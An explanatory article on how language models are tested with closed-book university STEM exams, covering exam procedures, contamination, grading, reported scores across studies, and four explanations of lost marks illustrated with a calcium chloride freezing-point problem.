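# What closed-book STEM exam scores show about a language model's knowledge and reliability

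## How a language model sits an exam without sources

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Researchers and AI companies often test these models with exams, including university exams in physics, mathematics and engineering. In a closed-book exam, the model must answer without a search engine, documents or any other outside source. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) named the task by analogy with a student who has to study and memorise the material before the test.

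An exam score alone doesn't show why a model lost marks. The model may lack the knowledge, fail to recall it or misapply it, or the exam itself may be faulty. A high score alone also doesn't show whether a teacher or student can rely on the model's next factual statement. This is partly because the score depends on how the examiners ran the exam as well as on the model.

### Where the answer comes from

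Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. T5, the model that Roberts and colleagues used, was trained to fill gaps in ordinary sentences, such as the missing surname in a sentence about a President Franklin born in January 1882. Facts help to fill such gaps, so training encoded them in the weights. Researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge. After some further training on questions and answers, T5 could respond to a question about Roosevelt's date of birth from the question alone.

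*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces how a stored fact gets from a model's weights into its answer. One of the study's questions is which continent Kenya is in. The word "Africa" appears nowhere in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 36 in the small Qwen model at the centre of the study, and each layer updates them. The model uses the final list for the question's last token to produce the first word of the answer.

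Wei and colleagues distinguished two kinds of information in that final list: which fact is needed, and the fact itself. In the Qwen model, the first kind grew stronger earlier and began to affect later layers while the second was still forming. To check this, they reversed the part of the list that separated a question about Kenya from one about China, and both the answer and the later continent information shifted. The order was less clear in the two other model families they examined, so this is a rough account of how recall can work and has not been shown to hold generally.

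Parametric knowledge, which a model stores in its weights, is awkward to examine for two reasons. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that training does not guarantee that any particular fact ends up in the weights. They also noted that a closed-book model does not show where an answer came from and, when unsure, can produce one that merely looks realistic.

### Search, calculators and code

The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes the knowledge in a model's weights from the text in its context window (everything it can process at one time) and from external storage. Retrieval copies text from external storage into the context window before the model answers, which makes the exam open-book.

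How much retrieval helps depends on the passage retrieved. *NanoKnow* (2026), which compares closed-book and open-book answering, likens a general passage containing the answer to a textbook and a question-specific passage to an answer booklet. Models also often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

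A tool is any program that a model can call while it works on an answer, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs short programs that the model writes and returns the output. A code interpreter can integrate a function numerically or invert a large matrix, but the model still has to identify the equation that governs the problem. An exam that allows code is therefore still closed-book, just as it is for a student with a calculator. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a set of problems from physics research, follows the same rule and lets models run code but not search. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (2026) tests models in separate runs, one set with no tools and another with only Python. If a model recovers a lost mark when it can run code, the original error was more likely a faulty calculation than a missing fact, whereas a mark recovered through search suggests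 that the model lacked a fact.

A code tool can give a model some access to reference material. SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific work, includes a table of physical constants, and a tool with an internet connection lets the model look things up online.

### One exam run, from the questions to the mark

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, describe their procedure from start to finish. They took the 2024 and 2025 exams in electrical and computer engineering, which had 440 four-option multiple-choice questions. Before testing any model, they dropped seven questions whose wording or figure was too ambiguous or incomplete to establish a single right option. That is sensible, because keeping such questions would penalise models for the exam's faults, though the authors acknowledge that dropping them may slightly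 favour the models.

Exam scores depend a good deal on the answer format. Given four options, a model can check each against the question, discard one with the wrong units, or guess blindly and be right a quarter of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that scores fall on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, when the options are removed and the questions are otherwise unchanged. The format can also change how models rank. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that some models that do well on multiple choice score markedly lower when they have to write their own answers.

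Of the 433 questions that Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad kept, 171 depend on a circuit diagram, waveform or other image, which they cropped from the booklet and attached to the typed question. Models tend to do worse on questions with figures. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) also found that models did worse on such questions, using problems from a standard undergraduate textbook. A model may know the electronics but misread which way a diode points, so a lost mark on a figure question is weak evidence of missing knowledge.

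The prompt for each Iranian question ended with an instruction to reply with the option number only. The script opened a new conversation for each question, so that nothing carried over, and supplied no worked examples. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, compares four widely used programs for GPQA-Diamond. Some prompt the model to think step by step, and some require a last line in a fixed form. They also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. These choices usually matter little for recent models on a simple exam, and in its own check, Epoch AI could not distinguish their effect from noise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point.

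Next, the examiner should switch off the model's tools. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad reached all their models through Perplexity, a commercial website with built-in search, and did not explicitly disable the search, so some of the answers may have come from the web. The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports results for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions. Anthropic ran the exam once without tools and once with search and code. For the second run, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model review the transcripts, and re-marked as wrong any answer confirmed to have come from such a site.

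Thinking is the text that a model generates before its final answer. The model can use it to write down a formula, substitute the numbers and try a second method. The exam stays closed-book however long the model thinks, because thinking brings in no outside information. OpenAI lets developers set the amount of effort, with options ranging from none to max depending on the model. Higher settings improve quality but are slower and cost more. Two scores for the same model can therefore come from quite different amounts of thinking.

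A model's thinking may run to tens of thousands of tokens and counts toward the same limit as its visible answer, so a response can end before any answer appears. A blank response caused by this limit doesn't measure the model's knowledge of engineering. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Many examiners therefore ask each question several times and report mean accuracy, which is the number of right answers divided by the total number of attempts. Anthropic averaged over 16 attempts on one set of theoretical physics problems. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, specifies one pass through a 3,000-question factual test but five through a set of 40 problems. Repeating the 40 problems makes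 the score on them more stable, but it doesn't make them more representative of a whole subject.

Evaluators also choose how to combine repeated attempts, and several methods are valid. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on two of three attempts. Mean accuracy gives it two thirds of a mark, a majority vote gives it the full mark, and pass^k, which requires all k attempts to be correct, gives it nothing. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) reports the majority vote alongside the result of the first attempt alone.

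A person or a program must then find the answer in each response. In the Iranian run, an author read every response and recorded the chosen option; 8 of 3,464 responses contained no single identifiable choice and counted as wrong. More often, a program looks for a fixed pattern. Epoch AI gives no points on GPQA-Diamond unless the response states its letter in the required form, so some weak models score below random guessing. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), a test on fusion science, keeps a better record because it separates the causes of failure, marking each response as valid, cut off, empty, unreadable or a refusal.

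The last step is to mark the responses against an answer key, which gives the reference answer for each question. This is trivial for multiple choice, but marking open answers can go wrong. The program that marked T5's responses compared strings of text, and Roberts and colleagues found that it rejected answers over differences as small as "April 15th" versus "April 15". Today the grader is often another language model, which decides whether the response and the reference answer mean the same thing. Such a grader can handle differences in phrasing but makes errors of its own. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) collects evidence that model graders can be biased and inconsistent.

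Graders also differ in whether they give partial credit. If a solution picks the right conservation law and sets up the equations properly but drops a minus sign in the last line, all-or-nothing marking gives it zero, the same as a solution that starts from the wrong law. *PRL-Bench* has its grader check intermediate results as well as the final answer, so the first solution can keep part of its marks. The school science test marks recall questions right or wrong and gives conceptual questions 0, 0.5 or 1. All-or-nothing scores are less informative than partial-credit scores about whether the model lacked knowledge.

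A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. Most exams give an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book factual test that Anthropic reports, instead subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and gives abstentions zero. If a model's guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below one half. The hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, also penalises guessing when unsure. Two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how many false statements they made, if one abstained where the other guessed wrong.

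### What the model has met before

Students in a closed-book exam have to rely on their limited memories. Memorizing a ten-line derivation by rote is hard, so a student who reproduces one has usually understood part of it. A language model without search relies on what its weights retain from a vast body of text, which may include the textbook, the lecture notes, and published solutions to the same problem. Its correct derivation may therefore be new work or close to a copy, and either would get the same mark.

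An exam is supposed to test knowledge from textbooks, but a model's training data may also contain the exam questions or their solutions. This problem is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how questions can enter the data through blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, as well as copied test files. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well such tests measure what they claim to, considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

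Developers try to filter test questions out of the training data. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, they searched the data for runs of eight consecutive tokens that also occurred in test questions, and removed the matching documents. They acknowledge that this misses paraphrased or translated questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) stresses that discussions and fragments of solutions can also survive filtering and point towards the answer.

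It is less clear how broadly to define contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines three levels: exact copies of the test questions, questions with the same meaning, and different questions of the same kind. The broadest level would include practising on past papers, which nobody calls cheating when students do it. But a student works through perhaps a dozen papers, while a model's training data may contain thousands of variants of a standard problem. A good score on another variant shows some real competence, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar type of problem.

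New questions are the obvious way to avoid contamination, but they can soon end up in training data. Anthropic tested a model on mathematics problems drawn from research papers posted in June 2026, and could not rule out contamination because the training data might extend into that month. The Iranian exam papers and their official answers were public before the test began, and search was left on, so Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad advise treating their scores as upper bounds on closed-book performance.

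## What frontier models score on university STEM exams

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers began giving language models the exams of whole university courses. The models in those first studies are long out of date, but their scores show how quickly results changed.

### History: from GPT-4 to the first top marks

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, collected 5,579 text questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They put each question to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using eight different prompts. GPT-4 scored 55.9% when they asked the question directly and 65.1% when they told it to reason first. With a majority vote over the eight answers, GPT-4 scored 65.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%.

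At least one of GPT-4's eight answers was right for 85.1% of the questions. This suggests GPT-4 could sometimes find answers it did not give reliably. However, the figure overstates the model's ability because 62% of the questions were multiple choice, and eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 90% of the time.

GPT-4 also marked the open answers in that study, slightly more generously than human graders did. *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) instead had lecturers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology mark models' answers to ten of their own computer science exams. The lecturers did not know which model had written which answer. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, earned 59.4% of the marks, compared with 45.3% for the average student.

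Scores rose sharply with reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of thinking before they answer. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (Loubet, Zittlau et al., 2025) describes this change at a German university. In late 2024, researchers there tested four models on advanced thermodynamics problems, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 55.2%. In April 2025, they gave OpenAI's newly released o3 an exam that 90 of their students had taken a few days earlier. Fifty-eight percent of the students failed, and one got an A. o3 scored above 90%, higher than every student, with little variation over three runs.

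Contamination is unlikely to explain o3's result, because the exam was new. Guessing and raw calculating power are also unlikely explanations, because most marks go to analysing the problem and setting up the right equations, and few go to the final number. The model's one major mistake was on a fairly specialised topic, the caloric properties of a fluid of constant density.

### Undergraduate physics near full marks

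By the end of 2025, some question sets had become too easy to show differences between the best models. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, tested successive models on questions in classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. The questions came from earlier research at University College London and mix short explanations with longer calculations to imitate a standard undergraduate exam.

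Each model attempted every question three times, each in a new conversation. The prompt included the number of marks available and instructions to act as a top physics student and work step by step. People marked the solutions using a scheme that gave credit for intermediate steps. The table shows the average marks on the 18 questions that both older and newer models answered.

| Model | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
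|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (tested late 2024) | 83.0% | 87.0% | 58.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (late 2025) | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (late 2025) | 100% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

The 18 questions carry 161 marks, or 483 over three attempts. ChatGPT-5.1 lost five of them.

Models lose so few marks that the details of the mark scheme matter. In one five-mark question on electromagnetism, the mark scheme gave credit for stating that light is an electromagnetic wave. Models' solutions often relied on this fact without stating it, and lost credit. Donaldson and colleagues attribute these losses to a peculiarity of the mark scheme, which is plausible, since the omitted fact is among the best known in physics. A student who left it out would have lost the same credit, but an examiner should not treat the loss as evidence of missing knowledge.

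In another question, a square loop of wire moves away from a long straight wire that carries a steady current, and the solver has to find the magnetic flux, the induced voltage and the direction of the induced current. Almost every model up to early 2025 scored exactly 10 of the 11 marks, doing the calculation correctly but getting the direction wrong. The late-2025 models got the direction right on some attempts and wrong on others.

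Two things may have inflated these near-perfect scores. The researchers used the companies' ordinary chat websites and do not mention switching off web search. The questions also came from an earlier project, so newer models may have been trained on them. Both concerns are smaller for a second set of 15 questions, which the team wrote for this study and which require reading a diagram. On that set, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96.3% in quantum mechanics, while ChatGPT-5.1 scored between 93.7% and 95.8%.

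Models also score highly on engineering coursework. In *Low Effort, High Grades?*, Chen, Eggl and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 assignments from courses in programming, numerical methods and algorithms at a US public university. Overall scores ranged from 93.1% for GPT-4o to 98.5% for GPT-5-Thinking. Every model did worse on short conceptual questions than on long algorithm designs. The graders found wrong mathematics and incomplete explanations in the conceptual answers. They also found methods that the course had not taught, and an answer that uses such a method can lose marks even if it is correct.

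### Circuits and other figures

Figures lower scores much more in electrical engineering. *Evaluation of Generative AI Models to Support Student Critical Thinking* (Guo, Opara and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4.1 once each on 360 problems from an undergraduate circuit analysis textbook, ranging from Ohm's law to active filter design. A single rater marked every solution from 0 to 4 in up to six categories, such as reading the diagram, choosing formulas and calculating accurately. The table shows the share of problems on which each model got full marks in every applicable category.

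| Type of problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image (about 107 problems) | 90.7% | 90.7% | 85.4% |
| Circuit diagram (about 230) | 74.8% | 65.7% | 41.2% |
| Plot or waveform (about 23) | 82.6% | 91.3% | 66.7% |

Scores drop on problems with circuit diagrams partly because those problems have extra marking categories where a model can lose marks. The three categories that apply to every problem (procedure, formulas and calculation) allow a fairer comparison. When there was a diagram, GPT-5's average in these fell only from 3.96 to 3.78 out of 4, while Grok-4.1's fell from 3.89 to 2.99. Grok-4.1 could evidently analyse circuits described in words, so its trouble with diagrams is weak evidence of a gap in its knowledge of circuit theory.

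Guo and colleagues also conclude that 28.6% of the problems challenged all three models, but this is probably an artefact of the scoring. The figure comes from a group of 103 problems that averaged 1.97 out of 4, and the raw data contain a zero wherever a category did not apply. A problem without an image that earned full marks in its three applicable categories would therefore average exactly 2. There were about 107 such problems, and the models did best on them.

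Models also score lower on questions with figures in the Iranian doctoral entrance exams. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad report overall scores of 79.9% for GPT-5, 78.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.7% for Grok 4 and 71.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four scored between 82% and 84% on questions without figures, but GPT-5 dropped to 73.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 53.5% on questions with them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points lower in electrical engineering than in computer engineering. These totals are a misleading measure of its knowledge because 61% of the electrical questions had figures, against 23% of the computer questions. On electrical questions without figures, it scored 80%.

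The same study tested the models on every question in both Persian and English. Total scores were similar in the two languages, but each model answered between 14% and 20% of the questions correctly in one language and wrongly in the other. Each model had only one attempt per language, so lucky guesses and ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these differences. Even so, a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

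### A test that no model had seen

Physics teachers use concept inventories, which are standardised multiple-choice tests of whether students understand the ideas in a subject. Most well-known inventories have been online with their answers for years, so a model may score highly partly because they were in its training data.

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 new questions about how motion looks from different frames of reference, such as a riverbank and a moving boat. Neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online when they ran the test, in December 2025 and January 2026. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0%, the larger Gemini 3 Pro 88.6% and GPT-5.2 73.3%. A group of 267 first-year physics students had averaged 61.5%.

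The models cannot have memorised these items, so the 97% is good evidence that Gemini 3 Flash can apply familiar physics to new questions. Frames of reference are standard textbook material, though, so the training data very likely included many similar exercises.

The researchers also made each model describe the picture, reason about the physics and only then choose an option. This let them separate three kinds of error:

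- A visual error is a wrong description of the picture.
- A reasoning error is wrong physics, whether or not the description was right.
- A coordination error is a final choice that does not follow from the model's own reasoning.

Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers involved only visual errors. Gemini 3 Pro also made mostly visual errors, along with a few reasoning errors on two items. GPT-5.2 made all three kinds of error.

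One item shows how a visual error can look like ignorance. Alice passes under a bridge in a boat while a drone flies straight across the river. The question is whether the drone's speed is greater for Alice than for Roberto, who is sitting on the bridge. From the boat, the drone moves across the river at its own speed v and backwards at the boat's speed u. These motions are at right angles, so Alice sees a speed of √(v² + u²), which is greater than v. About 85% of the students got this right.

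In all 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 answered that the speeds were needed to decide. It described the drone as flying partly along the river, and for that path its answer would have been reasonable. Someone who saw only the chosen option would conclude that the model did not understand relative velocity, although its physics was correct.

Wording caused another misleading result. The first English translation of one item used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 chose a wrong option 97% of the time. With "attached" in its place, the model answered correctly in 80% of attempts.

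The researchers had turned off GPT-5.2's thinking so that they could fix its temperature. With thinking on, its average rose to 85–86%. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on an item about a pendulum in free fall, where it had made reasoning errors, but stayed near zero on the drone item, where it still misread the picture.

A model can also choose the correct option despite making an error. On a question about liquid in a container on a slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its 30 responses but chose the correct option every time. Its mistake happened to affect only one of the wrong options.

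### Statistics from school to doctoral level

McGee, Smith and Cabrera reported much lower scores in *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026). They gave 15 models 90 questions from four statistics exams: one for high school, two at the introductory college level and one for first-year doctoral students. Grok 4.3 did best, with 78.1% of its answers right, and Gemini 2.0 did worst, with 54.8%, but these figures cover only the 73 multiple-choice questions because the short answers still needed human marking. Only eight of the 73 were at doctoral level, so each of those questions changes a model's doctoral-level score by 12.5 percentage points.

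Before scoring the models, the researchers checked the answer key against the original exam for every question that no more than one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in the 25-question high-school exam. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. Uncorrected, each wrong key would have lowered the score of a model that answered correctly by four percentage points. The check could still have missed other errors, because it did not cover questions where two or more models chose the wrongly keyed option.

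Some of the remaining high-school questions could not be answered in this test because they depended on a result from an earlier question, and the models received each question separately. A model that pointed out the missing information got no credit.

This marking rule strongly affected the ranking. GPT-5 gave 49 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and left 17 questions without a definite answer. The much older GPT-4o gave 51 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and left 7 without a definite answer. GPT-4o is slightly ahead on accuracy across all 73 questions, at 69.9% against 67.1%, but GPT-5 got 88% of the questions it answered right, against 77% for GPT-4o.

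However, at most seven questions depended on a missing result, so at least ten of the 17 that GPT-5 left unanswered had no such defect and should not count in its favor.

### Why some tests give 98% and others 60%

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 took four of the tests described above, so the tests can be compared on roughly the same models.

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
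| Engineering coursework (Chen and colleagues) | Average share of marks | 98% | 97% |
| Circuit problems without images (Guo and colleagues) | Problems with full marks | 91% | 91% |
| Doctoral entrance questions without figures (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad) | Right options | 84% | 83% |
| Circuit problems with diagrams (Guo and colleagues) | Problems with full marks | 75% | 66% |
| Doctoral entrance questions with figures (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad) | Right options | 73% | 72% |
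| Statistics exams (McGee and colleagues) | Right options, with abstentions counted as wrong | 67% | 67% |

Both models score about 30 points lower on the test at the bottom of the table than on the one at the top. Different thinking settings may explain some of this gap, since McGee and colleagues do not report theirs, but most of it probably comes from differences between the tests.

Scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. In the late-2024 thermodynamics tests that Loubet and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 scored 88.6% on simple problems and 47.5% on advanced ones. Test writers choose the difficulty to suit their purpose. A lecturer needs questions that separate strong students from weak ones, and some of these are easy for every current model. Benchmark designers want to separate models instead, and if they keep only questions that current models get wrong, those models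 will score badly whatever else they know.

Scores also fall when answers get no partial credit. On circuit problems without images, GPT-5 earned 99% of the available marks with partial credit, but it got full marks on only 91% of the problems.

Finally, some recent papers test old models. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, used exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 56.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.5%, while blind guessing would have given 28%. The paper appeared in April 2026, but both models date from mid-2024. On the London electromagnetism questions, ChatGPT-4o scored 58.5% and ChatGPT-5.1 scored 98.0%. The Tel Aviv scores are therefore a poor estimate of how a current model would do on the same exams.

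### Models released since September 2026

The newest models' most striking results are on problems well beyond a normal university exam. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It tests models as agents, which means each model runs inside a program that lets it work in many steps and use tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. In a second set of runs, each solved 46. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, solved between 21 and 27.

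These results fit with *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of existing physics tests. It found that frontier models scored close to the maximum on leading benchmarks once experts had corrected faulty questions and marking.

Engineering tasks can still be much harder for the same models. *PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, 2026) sets 85 difficult tasks and also runs the models as agents with tools, so it is not a closed-book exam. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.6% in its best configuration and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from earlier in 2026, scored about 14%. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged part of the work, including its own, so small differences between the leading models deserve little weight.

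Models with high average scores can also answer inconsistently, even the newest ones. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures reliability over repeated attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort averaged 94.9% on single attempts but got only 74.3% of the questions right every time.

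## Four explanations of a lost mark

GPT-5.2 lost its marks on the drone question because it misread the picture, although its physics was correct. A wrong answer to a question with no picture can be just as misleading, because a model can lose the mark for any of four reasons: it lacks the knowledge, it fails to recall it, it misapplies a fact or makes a slip, or the exam is faulty.

### A freezing point as the test case

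One chemistry question can illustrate all four: what is the freezing point of a 0.50 mol/kg solution of calcium chloride in water, assuming full dissociation? Dissolved particles lower the freezing point of water, and the size of the drop depends on the number of particles and not on their kind. The formula is

ΔT = K × b × i

where K is a constant for the solvent (1.86 K·kg/mol for water), b is the concentration in moles of solute per kilogram of water, and i is the number of particles that each unit of solute releases. Calcium chloride, CaCl₂, splits into one calcium ion and two chloride ions, so i is 3. The drop is 1.86 × 0.50 × 3 = 2.79 K, and the solution freezes at −2.79 °C. Bouvier-Brown, in *11.6 Colligative Properties of Electrolyte Solutions*, a chapter of an online textbook, solves a similar calcium chloride problem in the same way.

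The question needs the phrase "assuming full dissociation" because some ions in a real solution stay paired and act as one particle. Magnesium chloride, like calcium chloride, would have an i of 3 if it fully dissociated, but another textbook chapter, *12.6 Colligative Properties of Electrolyte Solutions*, lists a measured value of 2.7. If calcium chloride had the same measured value, the answer would be about −2.5 °C.

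### The fact is missing

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* that knowledge is a critical bottleneck when models solve science problems. Scientific work depends on specialised concepts, basic theory and sometimes obscure findings, and reasoning is a poor substitute for a measured value that the model never stored. A fact may be missing because the training text rarely mentioned it, or because the model is too small to store everything in that text.

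Suppose a model can produce the formula and the three ions but not the value of K. It can give no answer, or it can use another number, such as water's boiling-point constant, 0.512, which gives −0.77 °C. The method is correct and the answer looks plausible, so a student would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

Li and colleagues' claim is broader than this example. It covers knowledge that a model failed to recall as well as knowledge that it never stored, so it doesn't rule out the next explanation.

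### The fact is stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues compare facts a model hasn't stored to empty shelves, and facts it has stored but can't recall to lost keys. They argue that the best models have stored nearly all the facts in the test, and that most errors now come from failed recall. They also argue that a model learns a fact in a particular context, and that recall gets harder the more a question differs from that context.

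To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the passage that preceded the fact in the original source and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They count the fact as encoded if the model is right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task. They count it as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four questions, which cover two wordings and two directions. The standard for knowledge is stricter because dependable knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction, while passing one task is enough to show storage. They turn thinking off for the encoding test because the model might otherwise work out a fact it had not stored.

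In the freezing-point example, a model might correctly complete a textbook sentence that introduces water's constant. But the exam question doesn't mention a constant, so the model has to recall 1.86 while solving a problem about calcium chloride. If it recalls 0.512 instead, it answers −0.77 °C, the same answer as the model that never stored the right value.

Unfamiliar wording may not be the most important cause of recall failure. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording alone, but models had more trouble with rare facts and with reversed questions, such as which solvent has a constant of 1.86.

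A model may also lose a mark because it fails to recall a fact it has learned. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this. If so, such training could raise a model's score without teaching it any new chemistry.

### The fact is misapplied, or a value is lost

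Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Classroom Final Exam* that models' main weakness is in long derivations. They divide an instructor's solution into a chain of sub-questions, each with a checkable answer. They argue that strong models can usually answer a single sub-question when given the earlier results, but often fail to produce and keep track of those results themselves. Models also tend to take more steps than instructors, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

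This explanation is plausible because a solver that is rarely wrong on any one step can still fail many long problems. If a solver has a 95% chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, its chance of completing ten steps without an error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This figure is only a rough illustration, because real errors are not independent and models do catch some of their own.

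In the example, an application failure would be to recall 1.86 and state that calcium chloride releases three ions, but then use i = 1, as though the solute were sugar, and answer −0.93 °C. A slip would be to multiply 0.93 by 3 and write 2.69. The model could also do all the chemistry correctly but report the drop, 2.79 K, when the question was about the freezing point. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* describes similar physics answers, in which a model found the necessary intermediate results but returned the wrong quantity.

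A model that misapplied a fact could answer −0.93 °C. So could a model that never recalled that the salt splits, which is a knowledge failure, or one that calculated 1.86 × 0.50 and then forgot to multiply by 3, which is a slip. An examiner needs at least the model's working to tell these errors apart.

### The answer was right, or the question was defective

Ansari and colleagues argue in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that faulty evaluation explains most of the apparent weakness of frontier models on physics benchmarks. They started from the observation that physicists who used the models in their work reported much stronger performance than the scores suggested.

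They count a lost mark as a model error only if the question is well posed, the answer key is right and the model's answer is wrong. They call it a grader error if the grader rejected a correct answer, and a benchmark error if the question or its key is defective. A missing assumption counts as a defect only if the answer depends on it and a solver cannot infer it from the question.

In the example, where the key is −2.79 °C, rejecting −2.8 °C would be a grader error. Many chemists would prefer −2.8 °C, since the concentration has only two significant figures. Textbooks also differ over rounding. The two chapters mentioned above each use an ion concentration of 1.1 mol/kg in a worked example with water, but one gives a drop of 2.0 °C and the other 2.1 °C. A strict grader that used either answer as its key would reject the other.

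Without "assuming full dissociation", the question would be defective, because a solver could defend an answer near −2.5 °C. The answer key can also be wrong. In one exercise in *12.6 Colligative Properties of Electrolyte Solutions*, a sodium chloride solution freezes at −0.93 °C. The key gives the sodium chloride concentration as 0.50 mol/kg, but the correct value is 0.25 mol/kg because each formula unit releases two ions. The error cancels out in the next step, so the final answer, a boiling point, is unaffected. However, a grader that marked intermediate values against this key would penalise a model for writing 0.25.

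Ansari and colleagues classify every case with a defective question or answer key as a benchmark error, even if the model also reasoned badly. A mark lost on such a question is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but classifying it as a benchmark error does not show that the model has that knowledge.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can change the test and see whether the model then gets the mark. The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Steps" here means the sub-questions of a worked solution and their answers.

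| Change to the test | Fact missing | Fact stored but not recalled | Fact misapplied, or a slip | Grader or question at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the fact | Yes | Yes | Usually not, but the fact may hint at the method | No, unless it fills a gap in the question |
| Allow more thinking | Only if the model can work the fact out | Often | Often, if the model checks its work | Usually not |
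| Reword the question | No | Possibly | Possibly, if the new wording points to the method | Only if the new wording removes an ambiguity |
| Supply the steps | Yes, if they include the fact | Yes, if they include the fact | Usually | Possibly, because the model may copy a wrong key |
| Have an expert re-mark the answer | No | No | No, apart from partial credit | Yes, or the expert discards the question |

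Several of these predictions overlap. Supplying the constant should restore the mark whether the model had never stored 1.86 or had failed to recall it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add that a key fact can make a problem easier by narrowing the search for a solution. For example, a prompt stating that calcium chloride releases three ions also indicates that the number of ions matters, so it could correct an answer of −0.93 °C even if the model had already stored that fact.

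More thinking can help in even more ways. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, attribute its benefit on simple factual questions to the extra computation and to related facts that the model writes down on the way to the answer. But a model can also use its thinking to check a multiplication or to work out a missing fact. Without a stored value for water's constant, it could calculate one from

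K = RT²M/ΔH

where R is the gas constant, T is water's melting point in kelvin, M is its molar mass and ΔH is the heat needed to melt one mole of ice. The result is 1.86. Calderon and colleagues call success of this kind inference without encoding. More thinking can also fail to help with a recall problem, because, as Gekhman and colleagues found, false facts in the thinking make a wrong final answer more likely.

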